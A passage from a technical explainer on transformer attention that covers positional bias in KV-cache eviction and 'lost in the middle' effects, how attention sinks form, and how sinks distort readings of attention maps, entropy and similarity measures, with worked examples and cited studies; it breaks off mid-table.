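Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *AhaKV* that the total attention a token receives falls with position, on average, even if queries and keys are random. In one head of a LLaMA2 model reading 3,600 tokens, H2O disproportionately deleted tokens after position 1,500. If every token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens, token 1 would receive a total of about 8.8 and token 1,500 about 0.9, so totals can fall steeply even if the later text is just as relevant.

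Gu and colleagues instead sum only the most recent rows, so that every earlier token has the same number of chances to receive attention. But *EMS* (2024) notes that these sums favour recent tokens, because position encodings tend to raise the scores of nearby ones.

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) found that the order of two instructions affected which one a model with a compressed cache followed. They tested five deletion methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Most methods kept more of the second instruction than the first, especially StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and SnapKV, which scores tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt. When they reversed the order, the models soon stopped following the instruction that now came first. The pattern didn't fully reverse, which suggests that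 content mattered too.

Their correction gives each instruction cache space in proportion to its length. They measured the effect with a score that weighs the two instructions equally. On Llama3, the correction raised this score by 0.22 for StreamingLLM and by 0.006 for H2O, though the H2O increase is within the margin of error.

Long-CLIP, a model that matches images to long captions, is biased towards early tokens in its behaviour as well as its attention. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found that attention scores in the model's last layer peak at the early tokens and decline steadily after about the tenth. A developer who concluded from this that the opening of a caption is the most relevant part would be partly right, because long captions usually begin with a sentence that summarises the image. Removing that sentence reduced retrieval performance by 17.1%.

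Swapping the first and fourth sentences of the caption lowered performance by 9.7%, even though it removed no information. The model therefore relies on the summary being at the start. Lavoie and colleagues then trained a version on captions with the summary sentence removed, the remaining sentences sampled at random, and filler added in front. This version spread its attention roughly evenly across positions and was less sensitive to sentence order.

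### "Lost in the middle" and newer models

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that language models used information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at the beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues linked this effect to a U-shaped attention pattern and proposed attention calibration to correct it. The pattern appeared regardless of the text's content, according to *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025). The calibration method, as described in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026), moves a fixed dummy segment through a series of positions, records the attention at each one, and subtracts this baseline from the attention on the real text.

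Later work has made the U shape look less universal. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reviews evidence that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the preference changes with prompt length. It also cites a finding that the bias becomes marginal in practical retrieval settings, where it also disadvantages distracting passages at the edges. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) traces the U shape to training on a mixture of tasks, some requiring recall from far back and others from the end. This fits the second experiment by Wu and colleagues.

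Newer models can still fail on a problem in the middle of a long prompt, depending on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of the longest prompts and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, still scored 32 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points of their accuracy at the end.

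All four of these newer models did worse when the filler was unanswered problems and the target problem was in the middle rather than at the end, by 16 to 56 points. Position may not be the only cause. Moving the target problem to the middle leaves a different unanswered problem just before the model's reply, and the model might answer that one instead. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. The study used only 50 problems per condition, so a difference of 4 points is two problems. It also didn't measure attention or test problems at the start of the prompt.

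### Testing for a position effect

Each of the following tests changes something besides position. Position influences attention weights, accuracy, and the effects of blocking attention, so the tests can be applied to all three.

The simplest test is to swap two passages. Suppose passage X gets a weight of 0.30 and passage Y gets 0.10 when X comes first, but X gets 0.12 and Y gets 0.20 when Y comes first. The ratio of X to Y is then 3.0 in one order and 0.6 in the other. If $c$ is the advantage of X's content and $p$ is the advantage of being first, both as multipliers, then

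$$c \cdot p = 3.0, \qquad \frac{c}{p} = 0.6$$

This gives $c \approx 1.34$ and $p \approx 2.24$, so most of X's lead in the first prompt came from its position. The calculation assumes that the two effects multiply. In practice, swapping the passages also changes the hidden states, because under a causal mask only tokens in the second passage can attend to the other passage. It also changes which text comes right before the question and can break references such as "the company". The passages should have the same number of tokens, because otherwise the swap also moves the text between them.

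To compare more than two positions, a developer can move one passage through every slot in the prompt and plot its attention weight. Each move also changes the passage's neighbours and shifts some of the other text. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* avoids these changes by masking everything except the segment that moves, which is one of six parts of an image caption. But masking also removes the other parts' competition for attention, so the result may not hold for a full prompt.

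Neutral filler can help separate the effect of a passage's position from the effect of its distance to the question. Filler before the passage moves it away from the start but keeps its distance to the question the same, and filler after the passage does the opposite. The filler should go after the BOS token, which is often an attention sink. Lavoie and colleagues put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of captions, and retrieval got worse in all four models they tested. Filler also makes the prompt longer, which dilutes the attention weights. Zhang and colleagues' results with different fillers suggest that filler may not be neutral.

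A position baseline can come from a dummy passage, as in Hsieh and colleagues' method, or from averaging the same head's weights over many prompts of the same length. Neither method isolates position completely, because a dummy passage has content of its own and an average includes the effect of whatever usually appears at that position. Long-CLIP's captions, for example, usually open with a summary sentence, so an averaged baseline for the first tokens would include the attention that sentence attracts.

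The ranking can also depend on whether you subtract the baseline or divide by it. Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.10, and another has 0.04 against 0.01. Subtraction puts the first passage ahead, by 0.05 to 0.03, while division puts the second ahead, by 4.0 to 1.5. Subtraction measures how much more attention a passage received than is normal for its position, and division expresses its attention as a multiple of that normal level.

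## How attention sinks form

In many heads of a causal model, the first token gets most of the weight in almost every row, whatever that token is. This makes it an attention sink. The pattern holds even in the last row, where the causal mask gives the first token no advantage. Models develop sinks during training, and researchers have traced how several models produce them, but it is less clear why training favours them.

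### Where sinks appear

The term "attention sink" comes from attempts to make long text generation more efficient. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that a cache of only the most recent tokens works until the text's first few tokens drop out, when the model's predictions suddenly become far worse. Keeping four initial tokens in the cache fixes the predictions, which is why StreamingLLM keeps the first few.

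The pattern was known earlier. BERT has no causal mask, and its sinks are the [CLS] marker at the start of the input, the [SEP] marker at the end of each segment, and full stops. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply to the input.

In causal models, the first token is by far the most common sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also cites reports of sinks on words that carry little meaning and have no fixed position. Sun and colleagues describe how full stops and newlines can become sinks. Image models also have sinks on the [CLS] token, certain image patches and extra learned tokens called registers, according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026).

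### How to measure a sink

Published figures on sinks depend heavily on how a sink is defined. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) average the first column of each head's map and call the head a sink if the average exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, sinks make up 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also report that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to BOS in a typical prompt. This figure is close to the 78%, but it is a share of attention weight rather than of heads.

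In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a threshold of 0.3 and find that 94% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B are sink heads, twice the share Barbero and colleagues report for the same model. The two studies used different thresholds and different texts, and a sink rate means little without its threshold.

Early rows spread attention over few tokens, so they inflate these averages just as they inflate column totals. If a head spreads its attention evenly in a nine-token prompt, its first column averages 0.31, so a head with no preference would count as a sink head at a threshold of 0.3. In a 40-token prompt, the average is 0.11 over all rows and 0.03 over the second half. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, use only the second half for this reason. They average the weight on position 1 over all heads in layers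 4–11 of GPT-2's 12 layers and get 0.563. They leave out the other layers because sinks are weaker there.

### From a feed-forward block to a bright column

Sun and colleagues traced how attention sinks form, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. First, one or two early feed-forward blocks add extremely large values, called massive activations, to a few channels of certain tokens' hidden states. These values come from the second layer's feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B and from the seventh layer's in Qwen3 8B.

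For these channels, the block acts roughly as an amplifier for one direction. If $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised hidden state and $s$ is that direction, the output in channel $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large for a few channels. Because of the square, a token that is ten times as well aligned with $s$ gets an output a hundred times as large. The affected channels share nearly the same $s$, so they all spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Later blocks typically add values to these channels that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the spike stays in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels it.

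The model then normalises each token's vector to a standard length before the attention block. The following invented example has four channels, and two of the tokens have a spike in the first channel.

| Token | Hidden state | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (1000, 3, −2, 1) | (2.000, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002) |
| Full stop with a spike | (500, −3, 2, 1) | (2.000, −0.012, 0.008, 0.004) |
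| Ordinary word | (2, 3, −2, 1) | (0.94, 1.41, −0.94, 0.47) |

After normalization, the vectors for the two tokens with spikes are almost identical, because the spike determines each vector's length and dividing by that length shrinks every other component to almost nothing. The attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the first token is, and the head computes nearly the same key from it in every prompt.

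A head can learn queries that match the first token's fixed key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. In such a head, the first token gets a high score from almost any query. In other heads, the queries match this key no better than they match the rest, so no sink forms.

The match depends on direction, not length. In LLaMA3-8B Base, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has a much longer hidden state than other tokens but a much *shorter* key. Its score is high because the angle between the key and the queries is small. Its value vector is also short. (Whether sinks still carry information is disputed, and *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that their values actively counteract weak attention.)

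Heads also need enough key dimensions to separate the sink key from the others. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different head sizes, the share of sink heads rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per key to 46% with 128.

### Why it is usually the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed transformation of its own hidden state, while every later token's output mixes information from itself and earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues found that this transformation moves the first token towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines can also produce them later in the sequence, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

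Peng and colleagues call the responsible part of the network the P0-Sink Circuit, after position zero, and locate it in the first two layers of Llama models. Part of their explanation is that averaging shortens vectors. If all value vectors have length 1 and any two have an expected dot product of $c$, the expected squared length of a mixture with weights $p_i$ is

$$c + (1-c)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With $c = 0.25$ and ten equal weights, the length is about 0.57. The average length also falls in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.87 for the first token to 0.59 at position 64.

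However, a long attention output doesn't seem to be enough to make a token a sink. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn an ordinary token in Llama 2 7B into a sink. The token, at index 10, became a sink when they blocked it from attending to earlier tokens, and also when they exaggerated how far its attention output differed from the average output. It did not become a sink when they multiplied the output by the same factor, which makes the output longer without changing its direction. A token seems to become a sink when its output stays distinctive because the head hasn't averaged it with others.

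During debugging, a test that stops a token from attending to earlier ones can create a new attention sink at that token. A mask that keeps retrieved documents separate can have the same effect.

### Sinks without massive activations

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but either can occur largely without the other. Sun and colleagues showed this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changing one part of the design or training at a time.

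| Change | Share of sink heads | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that treats each channel separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss computed only from position 1,024 on | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the hidden state | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |

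Extra normalisation cut the largest activation by 86% but left the sinks almost unchanged. Ignoring the first 1,024 positions in training made the activations ten times as large, yet most of the sinks disappeared. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a recognisable key, and a model learns another during training if its design prevents them. A developer who looks for sinks by searching for extreme values could miss them in a model with different normalisation.

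### Position or the BOS token?

A BOS marker usually comes first and has its own embedding, so either its position or its embedding could cause the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues separated the two in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by changing one component at a time. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code.

| Change | Average weight on position 1 |
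|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Token embedding at position 1 set to zero | 0.561 |
| First positional embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Positional signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped after the first feed-forward block | 0.035 |
| The same swap with the raw positional embeddings | 0.557 |
| Learned query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| Three key-matrix columns for the massive activations set to zero | 0.367 |
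| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

Evenly spread attention would give position 1 a score of about 0.034 on this measure. Replacing the first positional embedding lowers position 1's actual score below that, while removing the identity of the token there, which the paper calls BOS, barely changes it.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query in a head. The first feed-forward block turns the first positional embedding into a vector with massive activations in three channels, and the resulting key lines up with the query bias. The bias therefore adds the same amount to every query's attention score for position 1. Setting the bias to zero still leaves almost half of the sink, so other components must contribute.

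Many Llama-style models form sinks even though they have neither a query bias nor positional embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit explains all sinks, and that a fix aimed at one component may fail in another model.

In some models the identity of the BOS token matters. Peng and colleagues removed the token from the input of several models, and Barbero and colleagues did the same with models of about 120 million parameters that they trained themselves. Both groups used a threshold of 0.3.

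| Model | Sink heads with BOS | Sink heads without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 94% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from the third layer on | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87% | 2% |
| Small model trained with BOS always first | 91% | 0% |
| Small model trained without BOS | 65% | 65% |

In Llama, the attention sink re-forms within two layers on whichever token comes first, but in Mistral it doesn't. Peng and colleagues attribute this difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which prevents later tokens from attending directly to BOS, but they didn't train matched models to test the explanation.

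Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that the training format matters. They trained a small model with BOS at the start of every sequence. Without BOS, the sink disappeared and the model predicted text much worse, with its loss rising from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained with BOS before each document and attention restricted to tokens in the same document, 83% of heads were sink heads when the input had BOS and 50% when it didn't. Training sequences are often cut from a long stream of documents, so many can start in the middle of one. This may be why some models learn to use any first token as a sink.

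### Why models learn sinks

The most common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that should contribute very little puts most of its weight on a token with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, whose value vector is the shortest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) offers a proof that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a head has to respond only to a trigger.

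Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to 1 also removes the sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each key independently, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. A gate can have a similar effect by scaling down a head's output when it isn't useful. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating cuts attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, gating worked only when the gate depended on the current hidden state. Fixed gates left 41–44% of heads as sink heads, compared with 46% without a gate.

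The sigmoid result has a second possible explanation. Li and colleagues point out that without the sum-to-one rule, the first token's attention output no longer stands out from the others. The sigmoid therefore removes both the need for a sink and the signal that picks out the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink, an extra softmax entry that gives the weight somewhere to go other than a token. It absorbed a lot of weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

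Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and over many layers the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes in very little. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the hidden states without BOS than with it. The theory predicts more sinks in larger models, which fits the Llama 3.1 figures, and in models trained on longer contexts. Their small models had almost none when trained with 128-token contexts and many more at longer lengths.

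Sun and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that second prediction. In their models, the share of sink heads was 42% with a maximum training length of 256 tokens and 46% with 4,096. It fell to 13% when only positions after the first 1,024 counted towards the loss, although mixing should be strongest at those positions. They conclude that sinks help a head focus on nearby tokens by taking weight away from distant ones. Barbero and colleagues' models were much smaller and trained on a twentieth of the data, so the range of lengths over which sinks appear may differ. But over-mixing alone doesn't explain why sinks become much rarer in models trained only on long-range predictions.

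Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, a constant that takes up extra attention and adds little to the output. This description fits both the small angle between the first key and the queries in Llama and the constant extra score in GPT-2. It explains the mechanism of a sink better than the reason a model would need one.

Another proposal is that the first token serves as a geometric reference point for heads throughout the network. It can do so because it is always visible and, after the early layers, the direction of its vector hardly changes from one text to the next. Peng and colleagues tested a related idea by reserving a set of channels for the first position when training 1-billion-parameter models. In one comparison, this raised the share of sink heads from 54% to 71% and average benchmark accuracy from 52.3% to 54.6%. But a model with gated attention reached the same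 accuracy with sinks in under 1% of its heads, so although a stable reference point may help training, models can do equally well without one.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The softmax creates a need for somewhere to put unused weight, the causal mask makes the first token easy to recognise, and reduced mixing may be part of the benefit. The gating results are evidence against any claim that a capable model must have sinks.

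### Missing, doubled and repeated tokens

If BOS is missing, the first content word can become the sink. Suppose a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B starts with "Refund requests must be approved" and the software has left out BOS. Most heads will give a large share of their weight to "Refund", and a developer could wrongly conclude that the word has an unusually strong influence on the output. A quick check is to put a neutral word in front and see whether the bright column moves to it. If it does, the column was a sink. Restoring BOS is a better fix than leaving the neutral word in place, because the model's predictions may also be less accurate without BOS.

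Left padding can make an attention sink harder to recognize. The first real token can't attend to the masked padding before it, so it behaves like the first token of an unpadded prompt. If the prompt has no beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the sink may then appear on a content word well to the right of column 1 in the attention map, where readers are unlikely to expect it.

In Mistral, by contrast, leaving out BOS mostly removes the sink, and the weight it held goes to the other tokens. Content words then look brighter than in a run with BOS, although their pre-softmax scores may not have risen.

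A prompt can also have two BOS tokens, for instance when the chat template contains one and the tokeniser adds another. In a model with rotary encoding, the two have identical hidden states in every layer, because the second can attend only to itself and the first, and averaging two identical value vectors gives the same vector whatever the weights. Both tokens can therefore act as sinks.

In the invented "The cat sat" example, BOS had a weight of 0.58 and "cat" had 0.21. Adding a second BOS with the same score gives each BOS 0.37 and lowers "cat" to 0.13. Measuring only the first column would make the sink look weaker, although the two BOS tokens together now take 0.73 of the row.

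Accidentally doubling the BOS token may not noticeably affect the model's output. Peng and colleagues found that it raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B only from 2.66 to 2.68. More copies raise the loss further, especially in small models. With eight copies, the loss of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 3.22 to 3.92.

The same reasoning applies to any token repeated from the start of the input. Peng and colleagues cite a finding by Gu and colleagues that the first-token sink disappears in Llama and Mistral when the whole input is one repeated token. Every copy has the same hidden state, so nothing distinguishes the first one. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-2, because its positional embeddings make the copies different.

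A long run of identical tokens later in a prompt, such as a row of dashes in a log file, could also have almost unmixed attention outputs if the dashes attend mostly to one another. That condition produced a sink in Li and colleagues' experiment. If a separator line receives heavy attention in the map, shortening it to a single dash is an easy way to check whether the repetition is responsible.

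## How attention sinks distort a reading

Some developers take a bright sink column to mean that the token is important. Others delete the column because one cell near 0.9 makes the rest of the row look almost black, then read the remaining cells as if they held all of the head's attention. Deleting it discards the sink's weight, which is often the best clue to whether the head was doing anything.

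### What rescaling hides

Suppose a prompt consists of a BOS token and four content tokens, and two heads have the following last rows.

| | BOS | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Either head without BOS, rescaled | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without the BOS column, the two rescaled rows are identical, although head B gives the content tokens nine times as much weight as head A does. A developer who sees only the rescaled map would conclude that both heads rely equally on token 2.

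The sink share, the fraction of a row's weight that goes to sink positions, is 0.90 for head A and 0.10 for head B. A rescaled map should always include the sink share, so that readers can recover the original weights by multiplying the rescaled weights by one minus that share. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song et al., 2026) similarly reports the average weight on the first token next to the average weight on the other tokens when comparing attention designs.

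The order of rescaling and averaging also matters. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to BOS, 0.016 to "refund" and 0.004 to "policy", and another gives the same tokens 0.10, 0.18 and 0.72. If a developer rescales each head and then averages, the two words tie at 0.50. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.21 for "refund" and 0.79 for "policy". The results differ because rescaling first counts both heads equally, even though one has 2% of its weight on the text and the other has 90%.

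Some corrections keep the sink's column but change its value. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used attention to decide which tokens of a response should count most in training. They asked a model which of two responses was better and recorded how much its one-token verdict attended to each response token. In one Llama 3 model, the first token of a response had a weight of 12.55% and the second 3.35%. They reset the first token's weight to an even share, which would be 0.4% for a response of average length (about 250 tokens), and rescaled the others. Readers can judge how much the correction changed because the paper gives both the rule and the original percentages.

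The sink share can also differ between kinds of input, which a map without the sink column can't show. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, measured this share for each head on harmful requests, once with harmful answers and once with refusals. About half of the heads attended more to the sink with the harmful answers, and the rest did so with the refusals.

### Sinks outside the first column

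Dropping the first column doesn't always remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined long reasoning texts from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some tokens far into the text, such as tokens 1,120 and 2,768, behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. A developer who removes the same columns from every layer could therefore remove the sinks from layer 10 and still misread layer 30. These late sinks were weak or absent in small base models.

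An automatic search for sinks needs a threshold that suits the prompt's length. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), counts a token as a sink if its column total exceeds a chosen multiple of the average column total, and gives 1,000 as an example multiple. Every row sums to 1, so the average column total is also 1, and no column can total more than the number of rows. With a multiple of 1,000, no token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer can count as a sink. Averaging each column over the later rows, separately for each head and layer, works better for short prompts.

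### Entropy and similarity between maps

Developers often use entropy to find focused heads. For a row with weights $a_j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 bits if one token has all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads out. Heads A and B spread their attention over the content tokens in exactly the same proportions, but head A looks much more focused because its entropy is 0.64 bits, compared with 1.99 bits for head B.

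With a single sink that has share $s$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else, and $H_{\text{content}}$ is the entropy of the rescaled row. Both heads have an $h(s)$ of 0.47 bits and an $H_{\text{content}}$ of 1.69 bits, so the whole difference between them comes from the factor $1-s$.

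A low-entropy head may be idle. In the extreme case, a head puts all its weight on a sink whose value vector is zero, so its entropy and its output are both zero. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) includes tests based on the length of the head's output vector, which distinguish this head from one that focuses on a useful word.

Entropy is also a poor way to compare model designs. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that puts less weight on the first token, and reports higher entropy with it. The formula predicts such an increase even if the model distributes its attention over the content tokens as before.

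Similarity scores have the same weakness. If two heads have the rows (0.90, 0.10, 0) and (0.90, 0, 0.10), where the first column is the sink, the cosine similarity of the rows is 0.99 even though the heads attend to different words. Without the sink column, it is 0. The sink column can also lower the score, as it does for heads A and B, whose similarity is 0.25 with the column and 1 without it. A program that groups heads by the similarity of their full maps may mostly be grouping them by sink share. It is safer to report the similarity of the rescaled rows together with the difference in sink share.

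### Are sinks inert?

Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything, partly because they disagree about what "doing something" means. A sink can affect the output without carrying any information about the prompt. For example, the BOS token attends only to itself, so its representation contains nothing about the input, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*. In a given head, BOS always contributes the same vector, scaled by an attention weight that varies.

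The sink's value vector is usually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared its length with that of a typical value vector in the same head and found a median ratio between 0.05 and 0.30 in all the models it tested.

Removing a head that attends mostly to BOS often has little effect. When *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing those with high BOS weights barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This is good evidence that many such heads are dispensable on that test. However, other heads may compensate for a single missing one, and a different task may need different heads.

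*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Removing the head had no effect in some contexts and caused a large drop in performance in others. A developer should therefore call a head idle only for the inputs on which it was tested.

A head's high sink share does not establish whether removing it will help or hurt performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) ablated individual heads in models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing one head improved performance, while removing another with a similarly high sink score reduced it.

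*Contribution Weights* provides more direct evidence that the sink's own value vector matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the other tokens' value vectors, which average about 0.2 with one another. Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse.

They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that add up when a head gives a little weight to many irrelevant tokens. A fixed vector can do this, so the result is consistent with the finding that BOS carries no information about the prompt, but it is evidence against treating the sink as an empty slot.

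Sinks later in the text can carry information, because they can attend to what came before them. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that such sinks "catch, tag and release" other tokens. Their example is a small model that has to average only the numbers after a separator. In the first layer, those numbers attend to the separator, which tags them by adding a large value to a spare channel of their hidden states. In the second layer, the last position attends only to the tagged numbers and averages them. The model needs the separator to pick out the right numbers, even though the separator has no meaning of its own.

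In Phi-3 Medium, two sinks in a layer 3 head attracted attention from different tokens, and the head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to. The same grouping was visible in layer 17. This shows that the tag identifying each token's sink persists across layers, but not that the model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues further tested their claim by comparing ways of compressing the model. Versions that lost some of the sinks benefited less from examples in the prompt. This is weak support, because compression changes much else in a model. They also limit their claim to later sinks and accept the usual explanations for the first token.

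In an unedited model, BOS carries no information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues changed this by letting BOS attend to the whole prompt in one layer, while every other token kept its normal mask. Later tokens could then get a summary of the prompt from BOS. Across four vision-language models, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with step-by-step prompting alone, with standard deviations of around 1 point. The sink also became weaker, and more attention went to the prompt's content.

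### Checking one head

To find out what a sink contributes, a developer can start by comparing the length of its value vector with the lengths of the others in that head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found two groups of sinks in DINOv2, an image model. Their attention maps can look alike, but in one group the sink's value vector was less than 0.2 times the usual length, so attending to it left the hidden state almost unchanged. In the other group, the value vector had a normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position.

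The 0.2 threshold comes from image models, so it is only a starting point for language models. A token with a short value vector can still dominate its head's output. If BOS in head A has a value vector 0.2 times as long as the others, it contributes a vector of length 0.18, while all four content tokens together contribute at most 0.10. The output is short compared with what the head would produce by attending to content, but most of it may come from BOS.

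The next step is therefore to compare the length of the head's whole output on the failing prompt with its length on prompts where the sink share is low. If the output is much shorter on the failing prompt, the head is probably idle there. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a sink with a long value vector dominates the head's output at many positions.

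A developer can test whether a sink carries information about the input by replacing its value vector with the one from another input. *A Unifying View* did this in image models. For sinks with short value vectors, neither the replacement nor setting the value to zero changed the final representation much. For the other group, setting the value to zero had a large effect, but a sink value from a different image worked almost as well as the original. Most of what those sinks contributed was therefore the same for every image.

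### Bright patches in images

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and turn them into tokens, so developers can draw the attention weights as a heat map over the image. A sink appears as a bright spot, often in the background. Suppose a model is given a question about a photograph and wrongly outputs that a man is holding an umbrella, and the heat map highlights a patch of sky. That patch may be bright whatever the question is, so a developer who concludes that the model made the error because it attended to the wrong place could be wrong.

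Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, found massive activations on image tokens in ten of 25 vision-language models, on 1.7% to 100% of the images depending on the model. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention that the text after the image gave to all image tokens. In nine of the ten models, a sink formed in about 97% of the runs with a massive activation, almost always on the token with the activation. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, a sink formed in only 24–34% of those runs. Some models also formed image sinks without massive activations.

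The affected tokens tend to be the ones with the least in common with the rest of the image. Being in the background isn't enough for a token to be affected. In one picture given to Qwen3-VL-8B, two patches of the same sky had similar activations at first, but only one developed a massive activation, at layer 16.

These bright spots are also unstable. Ngnawé and colleagues could create or remove a massive activation by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, too little for a person to notice. This worked in nine of the ten models, and the answers to yes/no questions stayed the same in 93–100% of attempts. Ordinary image corruption, such as noise, could also move the activation to another patch. Two nearly identical photographs can therefore produce the same answer but quite different heat maps.

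One simple check on a bright patch is to ask an unrelated question about the same image. If the image comes before the question, the causal mask keeps the image tokens' hidden states the same, so a patch that stays bright is probably a sink. Another check is to add a little noise to the image. If the bright spot moves but the answer doesn't change, the spot is a poor explanation for the answer.

Removing sinks automatically can erase nearly all of a heat map. One common method flags a token as a sink if its value in certain channels is at least 20 times the token's own typical value. In 21 of the 25 models, this flagged 83–100% of the image tokens.

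Attention sinks also distort the maps of image encoders. In the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models that *A Unifying View* examined, the [CLS] token is the main sink in early layers, and image patches are the main sinks in later ones. Leaving out [CLS] therefore removes the main distortion from the early maps but not from the late ones.

### Learned sink logits and gated attention

Some newer models have a built-in way for a head to contribute little, which changes what their attention maps contain. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, each head has a learned number $b$, called a sink logit, that competes with the tokens in the softmax:

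$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sink logit has no token and no value vector. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the sink's share of the attention weight before multiplying the weights by the values, and doesn't rescale the rest. The token weights that the model uses therefore sum to less than 1.

In the "The cat sat" example, a sink logit of 3.0 would change the row as follows.

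| | BOS | The | cat | sat | Sum |
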